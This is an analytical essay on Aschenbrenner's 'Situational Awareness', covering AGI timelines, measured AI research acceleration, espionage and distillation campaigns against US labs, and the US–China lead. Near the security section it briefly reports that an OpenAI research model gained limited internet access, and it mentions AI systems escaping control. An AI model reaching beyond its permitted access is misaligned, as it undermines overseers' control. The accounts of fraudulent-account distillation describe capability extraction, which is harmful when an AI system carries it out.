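# Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" on AI lab secrecy and a US government AGI project

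## What does "Situational Awareness" argue, and what does the argument rest on?

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* online, a series of essays about the future of artificial intelligence that runs to about 165 pages. He forecasts that AI will match human AI researchers by about 2027 and far surpass people by the end of the decade. He expects the United States and China to race to build such systems, and the US government to end up running the American effort.

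Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, on its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. He says it did so because he asked outside experts to comment on a document about safety research. OpenAI regarded this as leaking sensitive information, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

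Aschenbrenner also stands to gain financially if investors believe his forecasts. He launched an investment fund for artificial general intelligence (AGI) alongside the essays, and Trent Kannegieter noted in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), an article for the legal website Lawfare, that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars on the same thesis. This financial interest is a good reason to check the forecasts, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

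### The terms

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called the *model weights*. A simple case is a straight line fitted to a scatter of points. The fitting produces two numbers, a slope and an intercept, and anyone who copies them has the line without needing the data or doing the work. A large language model has billions of such numbers, and anyone who copies the file likewise has the model.

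*Algorithmic secrets* are unpublished methods for training better models, or equally good ones with less computing power. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found a better way to split a training budget between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Aschenbrenner puts the gain in computing efficiency from these "Chinchilla scaling laws" at a factor of three or more. If DeepMind had kept the method secret instead of publishing it, a rival would have needed roughly three times the computing power to build an equally good model, but a spy could have given the rival the method in a page of notes.

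An *order of magnitude* is a factor of ten, so hundredfold growth is two orders of magnitude and threefold growth is about half of one. *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a lab buys a cluster of chips ten times as large and finds a method that needs a tenth of the computation, its effective compute grows a hundredfold, with one order of magnitude coming from the chips and one from the method.

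### The argument in five steps

1. AGI is plausible by 2027. Aschenbrenner's test for AGI is whether a model could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer.
2. Millions of copies of that model then do AI research and pack a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. This "intelligence explosion" leads to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.
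3. Superintelligence decides military power. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, one of the later essays, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years with the technological edge that let a US-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. He thinks a lead could even be enough to knock out a rival's nuclear weapons before their use.
4. An American lead buys time for safety, provided that China cannot steal its way level. A country two years ahead can stop for six months to make sure it controls its systems. With a lead of two months it would not dare.
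5. Private labs can neither keep such secrets from a foreign state nor manage superintelligence, so the US government steps in by 2027 or 2028 with an effort that he calls The Project.

Some steps in the argument matter more than others. If AGI arrived in 2037, Aschenbrenner's dates would be wrong, including the date of The Project, and the case for drastic measures now would fail, but his reasoning would still hold with a later start. If AGI arrived when he predicts but research sped up only modestly, it would take more than a few months to get from human-level systems to vastly superhuman ones. His claim that a lead of months could be decisive would then fail, though a lead of several years might still matter.

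Aschenbrenner's case against an international treaty also depends on his military claim. He argues that each side would gain too much by breaking a treaty, which is true only if the winner gains dominance. If nuclear deterrence outlasts the arrival of superintelligence, winning the race matters less and a treaty is more likely to work. If rivals can discover the key methods themselves, securing the labs preserves little of the lead and so adds little time for safety work. And if private labs can secure themselves, The Project loses one of its two justifications, leaving the claim that no startup can handle superintelligence.

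Whether American labs were leaking secrets in 2024 is a factual question that does not depend on when AGI arrives.

The essays also mix forecasts, recommendations and insider reports, which need different kinds of evidence. The dates are forecasts, and The Project is primarily one too, since Aschenbrenner predicts that it will happen. His recommendations are that labs must lock down their secrets, and that the United States must keep a lead and use part of it to work on safety. As an insider, he reports, for example, that the leading labs treat security as an afterthought, and that colleagues at AI labs agreed that avoiding careless errors would save most projects a factor of three to ten in computing power. He describes his material as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip" (SF being San Francisco). He was well placed to hear such things, but he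 mostly does not name his informants.

### AGI by 2027

In the first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measures past growth and extrapolates from it. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) could barely count to five, while GPT-4 (2023) beat most high-school students on the exams they take. Effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between the two models. He expected it to grow by another three to six by the end of 2027, with five as his best guess, and reasoned that a similar increase should bring a similar gain in ability. Since the earlier increase had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-schooler, the next might take them to the level of an expert.

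Aschenbrenner's best guess of five orders of magnitude is high by his own figures. He has computing power and algorithmic efficiency each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which adds up to about four orders in four years. His separate estimates for the two also total four. He calls two orders from larger clusters "very likely", and his best guess for algorithms is another two. Reaching five, which is ten times as much as four, seems to need a cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he calls only plausible.

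Aschenbrenner also expected progress from "unhobbling", changes that let a model use abilities it already has, though he could not measure this on the same scale. The chatbots of 2024 could make good use of a few hundred tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. He argued that a model that learned to plan, catch its own errors and keep going for millions of tokens could do the equivalent of months of work. He acknowledged that the labs were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out".

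Kannegieter thought that this and other caveats deserved much more weight. He objected to comparing models to schoolchildren, because models and people have different strengths. A typical high-schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter but can be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. His deeper objection was that language models could not reason at all and only matched patterns in their training data. GPT-4 never scored above 10 percent on arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits. The best model scored 43 percent on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles that don't use language, while humans averaged 84 percent.

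Kannegieter found little in the essays on data beyond faith that researchers would think of something. He also argued that because models make things up, an automated researcher that fabricated even a small share of its results, and then built on them, would soon be useless. He did not call any of these problems unsolvable, but he thought they would take new tools and more time. He cited a survey in which AI researchers gave work like their own only a 50% chance of being automated by 2060.

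Later results have weakened the objections about reasoning and reliability. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, rates them by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human programmer would need. According to figures in Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete four-minute tasks. OpenAI's o1, a "reasoning model" of the kind that Aschenbrenner's remarks on unhobbling had anticipated, reached 40 minutes in December 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase over GPT-4 in about three years. A model whose errors piled up as Kannegieter described would not complete a 12-hour task. The shortage of text did not stop progress either.

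His objection to the measure is stronger. Software tasks with a checkable result cover only a narrow part of a researcher's work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of public models, also reports that measurement has become harder as the models improve.

AGI, as Aschenbrenner defines it, had not arrived by late 2026. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks independently. His forecast still has a year left, and it looks much closer to coming true than Kannegieter expected.

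### A decade of progress in a year

The claim about automated research assumes AGI and is mostly arithmetic from there. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab in 2024. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of algorithmic progress would add up to five orders of magnitude. If automated researchers made that progress in one year, the result would be another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, this time starting from AGI. He calls this estimate conservative because it assumes only a tenfold speed-up from roughly a millionfold increase in research effort.

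Aschenbrenner concedes that several things could limit how much automated researchers speed up AI progress. He considers the most important bottleneck to be chips for experiments, since automated researchers would have no more of them than human researchers do. He answers that they could use the chips at least ten times more effectively, by removing bugs before a run and choosing experiments more skillfully. Partial automation is another limit, because if 70 percent of a job is automated, the remaining 30 percent soon determines how fast the work gets done. For that reason he allows for a delay of a couple of years, with the tenfold acceleration arriving by 2028. The counterargument he finds most compelling is from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why, if extra research effort is worth so much, the tens of thousands of academic researchers in the field don't already contribute more to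 progress at the leading labs.

In 2024, both sides were guessing about this. The best evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team reviewed internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team had benchmark scores for released and unreleased models and figures on training compute and staffing, and it interviewed roughly 15 employees, as Lorica recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Brinsa in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

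The published part of the evidence is a composite benchmark score, which rose at 1.9 times its earlier rate. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also rather slow, which may make later progress look faster by comparison. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on this.

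In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, but it need not conflict with overall progress only doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Effective compute grows through better algorithms as well as chips. If the contribution from chips stays the same, algorithmic progress must more than double for the total growth rate to double. Aschenbrenner attributes half an order of magnitude a year to each, so algorithmic progress would have to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. Cotra uses a range of two to three times for the speedup in algorithmic progress.

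She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to the discovery of better algorithms, in the simple form

rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays fixed, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of about tenfold, with wide uncertainty.

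By the same formula, making algorithmic progress ten times faster, as in Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion, would take roughly a hundredfold increase in labour, and more as ideas get harder to find. His 100 million automated researchers would supply far more than that. Anthropic's increase in labour, at around tenfold, was well short of it. At two to three times the old rate, a decade of algorithmic progress still takes three to five years.

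Aschenbrenner did not foresee how early the acceleration would come. He had expected anything short of full automation to raise the pace by relatively little, but METR found that the pace had doubled while AI was still mainly helping people do their research. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold that its own safety policy sets for dramatically accelerated progress. Earlier the same week, Anthropic had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

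METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that if the speed-up compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), extrapolates Anthropic's internal figures to near-full automation of its research by the end of 2027, which matches Aschenbrenner's date. Both extrapolations rely on short records from a single company, and nobody has yet observed the speed-up compounding for long.

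Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Those are algorithmic secrets, the kind of information Aschenbrenner had accused the labs of handing to China.

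## Were American labs leaking their secrets to China, and would tighter security stop it?

In *Lock Down the Labs*, one of the *Situational Awareness* essays published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, and that the damage would soon be irreversible. By the end of that period, in June 2026, Chinese labs had the most important new training method of those two years, but the public record suggests that they worked it out largely from published research.

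### What China could steal

Weights and algorithmic secrets become valuable at different times. A thief who took GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have had one soon-outdated model and would not have known how to build a better one. The weights of an automated AI researcher would be worth far more, because China could immediately run copies and start its own intelligence explosion, even if it had been far behind. Aschenbrenner says this may be the scenario that worries him most. Because protecting weights against a state takes years of preparation, he wanted the work to start right away.

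Aschenbrenner thought labs were developing the methods for AGI in 2024, so their algorithmic secrets already needed protection. He expected these secrets to be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He estimated that US export controls on chips perhaps tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs, while American labs leaked secrets worth as much as tripling computing power. He worried most about the methods for getting past the shortage of training text, without which, he argued, China would be stuck. He expected these methods to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and from training data written by models.

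*Situational Awareness* supports its claim of leaks mostly with an insider's description of weak security. Aschenbrenner writes that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks, and that some of them talked at San Francisco parties. Friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had emailed job offers to nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model. Google DeepMind, which he thought might have the best security of any lab, put itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* also expressed surprise at the rating, having assumed that Google was already at level 2 or 3.

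These facts suggest that spying would have been easy, but they don't show that it happened. The only documented theft from an AI company that the essay cites is the case of Linwei Ding.

### The Ding case

Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied text from internal files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a private account. He took more than two thousand pages between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). During this time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then began founding his own. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

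The stolen pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They would help someone build the computers used to train models. The Justice Department's list includes no model weights or methods for training better models, so the case is not an example of the leak that worried Aschenbrenner most.

The evidence linking the theft to the Chinese state also proved weak. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China catch up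 in computing power, but the judge was not persuaded and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, but in October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

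The case supports Aschenbrenner's claim that theft was easy. If a clumsy thief could copy files out of Google for about a year, a trained one could presumably do better.

### Theft that nobody can see

Harris and Harris (2025), of the US consultancy Gladstone AI, make a stronger claim than Aschenbrenner. They write in *America's Superintelligence Project* that all the frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning penetrated by the Chinese Communist Party. Lab insiders told them that nation states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything it did.

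Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, but their claim about stolen weights depends on insiders they do not name. The public incidents they list include phishing emails to OpenAI staff, the Ding case and a stolen Microsoft key that opened encrypted customer data. These incidents show that Chinese hackers and thieves were trying, and sometimes succeeding, but not that anyone obtained a frontier model. Harris and Harris also found that most labs had improved their security somewhat since early 2024.

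Someone who spies on a lab may not be working for China. Federal prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* mentions no Chinese connection in its summary of the charges.

The lack of a proven case is weak evidence that the secrets were safe, because a good spy leaves no trace and a lab that discovers a spy has commercial reasons to keep quiet. For the same reasons, the claim of total penetration is hard to refute. One indirect test is to compare Chinese models with American ones. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was getting "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code. If so, one might expect Chinese models to keep pace, but they have trailed by months. This test is not conclusive either,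 because a shortage of chips could hold back a lab that had every secret.

### Distillation

The best-documented transfer of AI capabilities to China is through *distillation*, which doesn't require a spy inside a lab. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Labs routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but American labs bar Chinese companies from distilling theirs.

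In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day.

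In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming six Chinese AI firms and the models each one targeted. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models, as quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out 'industrial-scale' theft* (2026). China's embassy rejected the accusation as an attack on the country's progress in AI. The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is weaker than saying the government directed them.

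Aschenbrenner's threat model doesn't cover distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a lab's finished model. The rival doesn't get the weights or the lab's training method. Isolating the data centre doesn't prevent this while the lab sells access to the model. After DeepSeek's distillation, the American labs tightened their controls, but Chinese firms kept their access through proxies and resellers, according to a congressional report described by ASIS International. A lab can watch for suspicious accounts, or it can withhold its best model and give up the revenue.

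Distillation alone is also unlikely to put a company ahead in a race, because the company has to wait until it can use the stronger model before it can copy that model's answers. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in an April 2026 memo that companies building on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

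### DeepSeek-R1 and the secret that China did not need

The reasoning models that followed the essays are a good test of the claim that China would be stuck without stolen methods. When OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, it said it had used reinforcement learning but did not publish the full method, and it hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on several tests, and published the model's weights and a paper explaining its method.

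In this method, the model makes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths question. A program marks each final answer, and training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the model gets 4 of 16 attempts right, with one point for each correct answer, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one 0.25 below. After many rounds, the model learns to check its work and spend longer on hard problems, although nobody has shown it how. R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason by this method alone, went from 15.6 to 71 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

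DeepSeek had published this form of reinforcement learning in February 2024, before o1 existed. It simplified a method that OpenAI researchers had published in 2017. Moonshot described similar work in the same week that DeepSeek released R1. Aschenbrenner had hoped to deny China reinforcement learning, among other approaches, but two Chinese labs had it working within eight months of his essay. Open publication and independent invention explain this well enough without theft.

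DeepSeek may still have had help from America. The release of o1 showed every competitor that the approach worked, which is useful to know before spending money on it. The US agencies say DeepSeek's distillation campaigns began in late 2024, just before R1. DeepSeek has said that it did not deliberately train on OpenAI's outputs, though web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Distilled answers could have improved the starting model. But R1-Zero's rewards came from checking its own answers, so distillation does not explain how DeepSeek found the method.

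Chinese companies can also learn American labs' methods legally by hiring their researchers. An experienced researcher knows what worked and what failed, and California does not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor. Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, moved to ByteDance in early 2025 to lead AI research there. Nothing public suggests that he took any documents, and background checks would not have stopped him from leaving.

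### From trading firms to sealed data centres

Aschenbrenner proposes tightening security in two stages. In the first, the labs would adopt the habits of secretive trading firms. People at such firms told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out a firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets. He thinks only dozens of people at a lab need the details of any given breakthrough, so the lab could vet and monitor them closely.

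The later stage resembles a secret weapons programme. Data centres would have no connection to outside networks and would be guarded like military bases. These rules would cover the computers that run finished models as well as those that train them, since a thief could take the weights from either. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in rooms built for classified material. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the National Security Agency would regularly test the defences by trying to break in.

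*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for the think tank RAND, is the usual standard for judging such measures. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
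| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

Aschenbrenner's early measures correspond roughly to SL3, and his later ones aim at SL5. The labs do not publish their levels. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, a speaker estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* also puts most labs at SL2 or SL3 and says that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Both are outside estimates, but both place the labs well short of the security needed to stop a determined state. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which specifies what the top level requires, is only in its first revision.

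Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than weights. Weights are one very large file, so a lab can protect them by limiting how much data leaves the building. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to attack algorithmic secrets, which are spread across code, messages and people's memories. Someone can reveal part of one in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen. So the sealed data centre does most to protect weights, which Aschenbrenner says will matter later. For algorithmic secrets, which he says matter now, cheap measures such as vetting staff and sharing details with fewer people would probably help most. Better monitoring of laptops might also have caught Ding.

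OpenAI has since adopted part of the later programme for a different reason. It cut live internet access from its frontier training in 2026 after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Aschenbrenner had anticipated this use too, calling security the first line of defence against AI systems that escape control.

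### What security costs

Strict security slows research, so a lab that adopts it alone may fall behind its competitors. Aschenbrenner argues that the country still gains, because it is better off doing research at 90 percent of full speed and keeping the results than going at full speed and having China steal everything.

Aschenbrenner's figures can be used for a rough estimate of whether tighter security is worth slower research. He expects algorithms to improve by two orders of magnitude in four years. If security slowed that progress by 10 percent, American algorithms would lose 0.2 orders of magnitude, leaving them less efficient by a factor of about 1.6, or about five months behind. If the United States would otherwise have a tenfold lead, or one order of magnitude, security would be worthwhile as long as it protected more than a fifth of that lead from theft.

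The result depends heavily on the assumed 10 percent slowdown. If full isolation halved the pace of research, American labs would lose an order of magnitude of progress over four years, as much as the entire tenfold lead. The result also depends on how much of the lead China could close without stealing. If distillation, hiring and its own research would close half of it anyway, security could protect only the other half, and would have to save 40 percent of that to break even. R1 suggests that the share China could close without stealing may be large. The calculation favours measures that barely slow research, but for algorithmic secrets alone it doesn't settle whether extreme measures are justified. Weights close to AGI are different, because a thief would get the results of all the research and all the training compute at once.

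A common objection is that a stolen recipe would be of limited use, because much of what a lab knows is *tacit* skill, which people gain by practice and cannot easily write down. Aschenbrenner's comparison with trading firms is a partial answer, since he believes that a short conversation could convey many of the key ideas. A rival could also hire people who have the skill. R1 weakens the objection further, because DeepSeek's engineers plainly had the skill to do such training themselves.

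Safety research would suffer too. Much of it consists of testing the most capable models for failures and trying out ways to monitor them, and strict security limits who can do this and how quickly. Aschenbrenner replies that a protected lead gives a lab time for safety work, but this helps only if the lab uses the time that way. He also argues that tightening security gradually would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown just before superintelligence.

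*Hot Take*, a forum post, suggests that secure labs might make the race worse. If anyone could steal a finished model, nobody would gain much by paying to build one, but with perfect security the winner could dominate everyone else. The best evidence against this idea, also from the post, is that investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI even though its security could not stop theft by a state. Aschenbrenner expects a race in any case, and thinks theft would make it more dangerous by shrinking the American lead.

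### The atomic precedents

Aschenbrenner supports his case for secrecy with a story from the Second World War. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbs few enough neutrons to be used in a reactor. Leo Szilard urged him to keep the result secret, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite in early 1941 and wrongly concluded that it would not work. Aschenbrenner says the Germans had no American result to check Bothe's against, so they chose heavy water instead, a mistake that "ultimately doomed" their nuclear weapons effort.

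Historians of the German project give a different account. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed in 1941 that impurities such as boron could explain Bothe's result, and reported this to the army's weapons office. According to the historian Mark Walker, the office understood that pure enough graphite would work but judged it too expensive to make, while heavy water was available from occupied Norway. In early 1942 the army decided that nuclear weapons would come too late to affect the war, and Germany never built the huge industry that a bomb required. Fermi's silence may have delayed the Germans, but it did not decide whether they got a bomb.

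Soviet espionage is a closer parallel, and it is less encouraging for his proposals. The Manhattan Project had many of the protections he recommends, including isolated sites, vetted staff and strict limits on who knew what. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and Theodore Hall independently gave it information about the design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American one.

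The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building an atomic bomb. It could not save more because Soviet engineers still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. Similarly, a Chinese lab that stole algorithmic secrets would still need the chips and the time to train a model. If it stole the weights, it would already have a trained model and would need only enough chips to run it.

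## How large a lead could the United States gain, and could it keep it?

Aschenbrenner expects that if American labs guard their secrets, they will gain an advantage over China equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He calls a lead of about two years "healthy" and thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. In late 2026, the best public Chinese models were roughly two to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured the gap and how.

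### Turning computing power into time

Comparing these figures means converting factors of computing power into years:

lead in years = log₁₀(advantage) ÷ orders of magnitude of progress per year.

Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, so a tenfold advantage equals two years of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude. At that pace, a tenfold advantage equals only about 1.3 years of progress.

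| Pace of algorithmic progress | Tenfold lead | Hundredfold lead | Value of a two-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders a year (Aschenbrenner) | 2 years | 4 years | factor of 1.2 |
| 0.78 orders a year (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | factor of 1.3 |
| 5 orders a year (intelligence explosion) | 2.4 months | 4.8 months | factor of about 7 |

This is why Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion. If Anthropic's algorithms were improving in late 2026 at two to three times his rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a two-month lead amounted to a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in algorithmic efficiency, far from the explosion he describes.

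The conversion assumes that both countries have equally good chips and that the follower has to make every discovery itself at the leader's old pace. Followers are usually quicker because they know what worked.

It also measures the age of a rival's algorithms rather than how far behind its models are. Models also improve through better chips and bigger clusters, and on Aschenbrenner's figures, growth in computing power and better algorithms together increase effective compute tenfold a year. A rival with equal computing power and algorithms ten times less efficient would therefore have models only one year behind. A two-year lead in models would require a hundredfold advantage in algorithmic efficiency, the top of his range.

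### What a lead would be worth in a war

Aschenbrenner's military argument in *Situational Awareness* starts with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the US-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. The coalition lost 292 soldiers and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence produced a century of military progress in a decade, a lead of two or three years would give about the same advantage.

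Technology only partly explains the result. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misplaced* (1996) that it was so lopsided because skilled coalition troops met Iraqi units that made basic mistakes, such as preparing poor defensive positions. The coalition had also spent years building its weapons and learning to use them. A superintelligence could design better weapons quickly, but someone would still have to manufacture them. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to do that eventually. He thinks hacking and small swarms of drones might be enough until then.

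Iraq had no nuclear weapons, whereas the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 warheads. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, that tiny drones could sabotage them, and that mass-produced interceptors could stop whatever China still launched. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted 99 percent of about 300 missiles and drones. Against 600 warheads, the same success rate would let six through. A president who attacked China would be relying on systems never used in a nuclear war to do better. Events since 2024 have not settled whether such systems are possible.

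There is better evidence on hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model, which can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, only to selected partners. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. By September a freely downloadable model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level. This comes from what an American developer told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee or reported publicly that month. The five-month lead was useful for repairing software but fell far short of military dominance.

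### China's chips, power and algorithms

Aschenbrenner thought China could catch up by outbuilding the United States and stealing its algorithms. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation used in Nvidia's A100. He estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B gave a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip. He did not think this would stop China, because manufacturing the processor itself accounts for less than 5 percent of Nvidia's price, and chips are only 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre.

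Aschenbrenner expected electricity to be the tighter limit. The largest cluster he foresaw would cost a trillion dollars and need 100 gigawatts. In a decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

So far, chips have limited China more than electricity has. Aschenbrenner left open how many 7-nanometre chips China could produce, and it has turned out to produce too few. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China also struggles to make the fast memory that AI chips need. Anthropic competes with leading Chinese labs and campaigns for tighter export controls, but executives at those labs also say that a shortage of computing power is holding them back.

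Chinese companies have partly worked around the shortage. Some rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres, which US export law does not prevent, and others use smuggled ones. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, trade data suggest that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

A shortage of chips would matter less if better algorithms could make up for it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. About 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that many in three months if they ran at 40 percent of their top speed. A large Chinese company could probably get that many chips, so a shortage would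 not stop it from using a stolen recipe.

Finding the next recipe is harder, because a lab has to run many experiments that fail. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This supports Aschenbrenner's emphasis on secrets, because China gains more from copying American results when it can run fewer experiments of its own.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many tests into a single index of model capability. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

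Other estimates compare closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download, and are relevant because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind on average by Epoch AI's method, which counts a model as having caught up once it is no longer significantly worse. If the model has to score strictly higher, the gap is six months.

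The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a larger gap when it tested one Chinese model in April 2026. It estimates a model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as an examiner might when students have sat different papers. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

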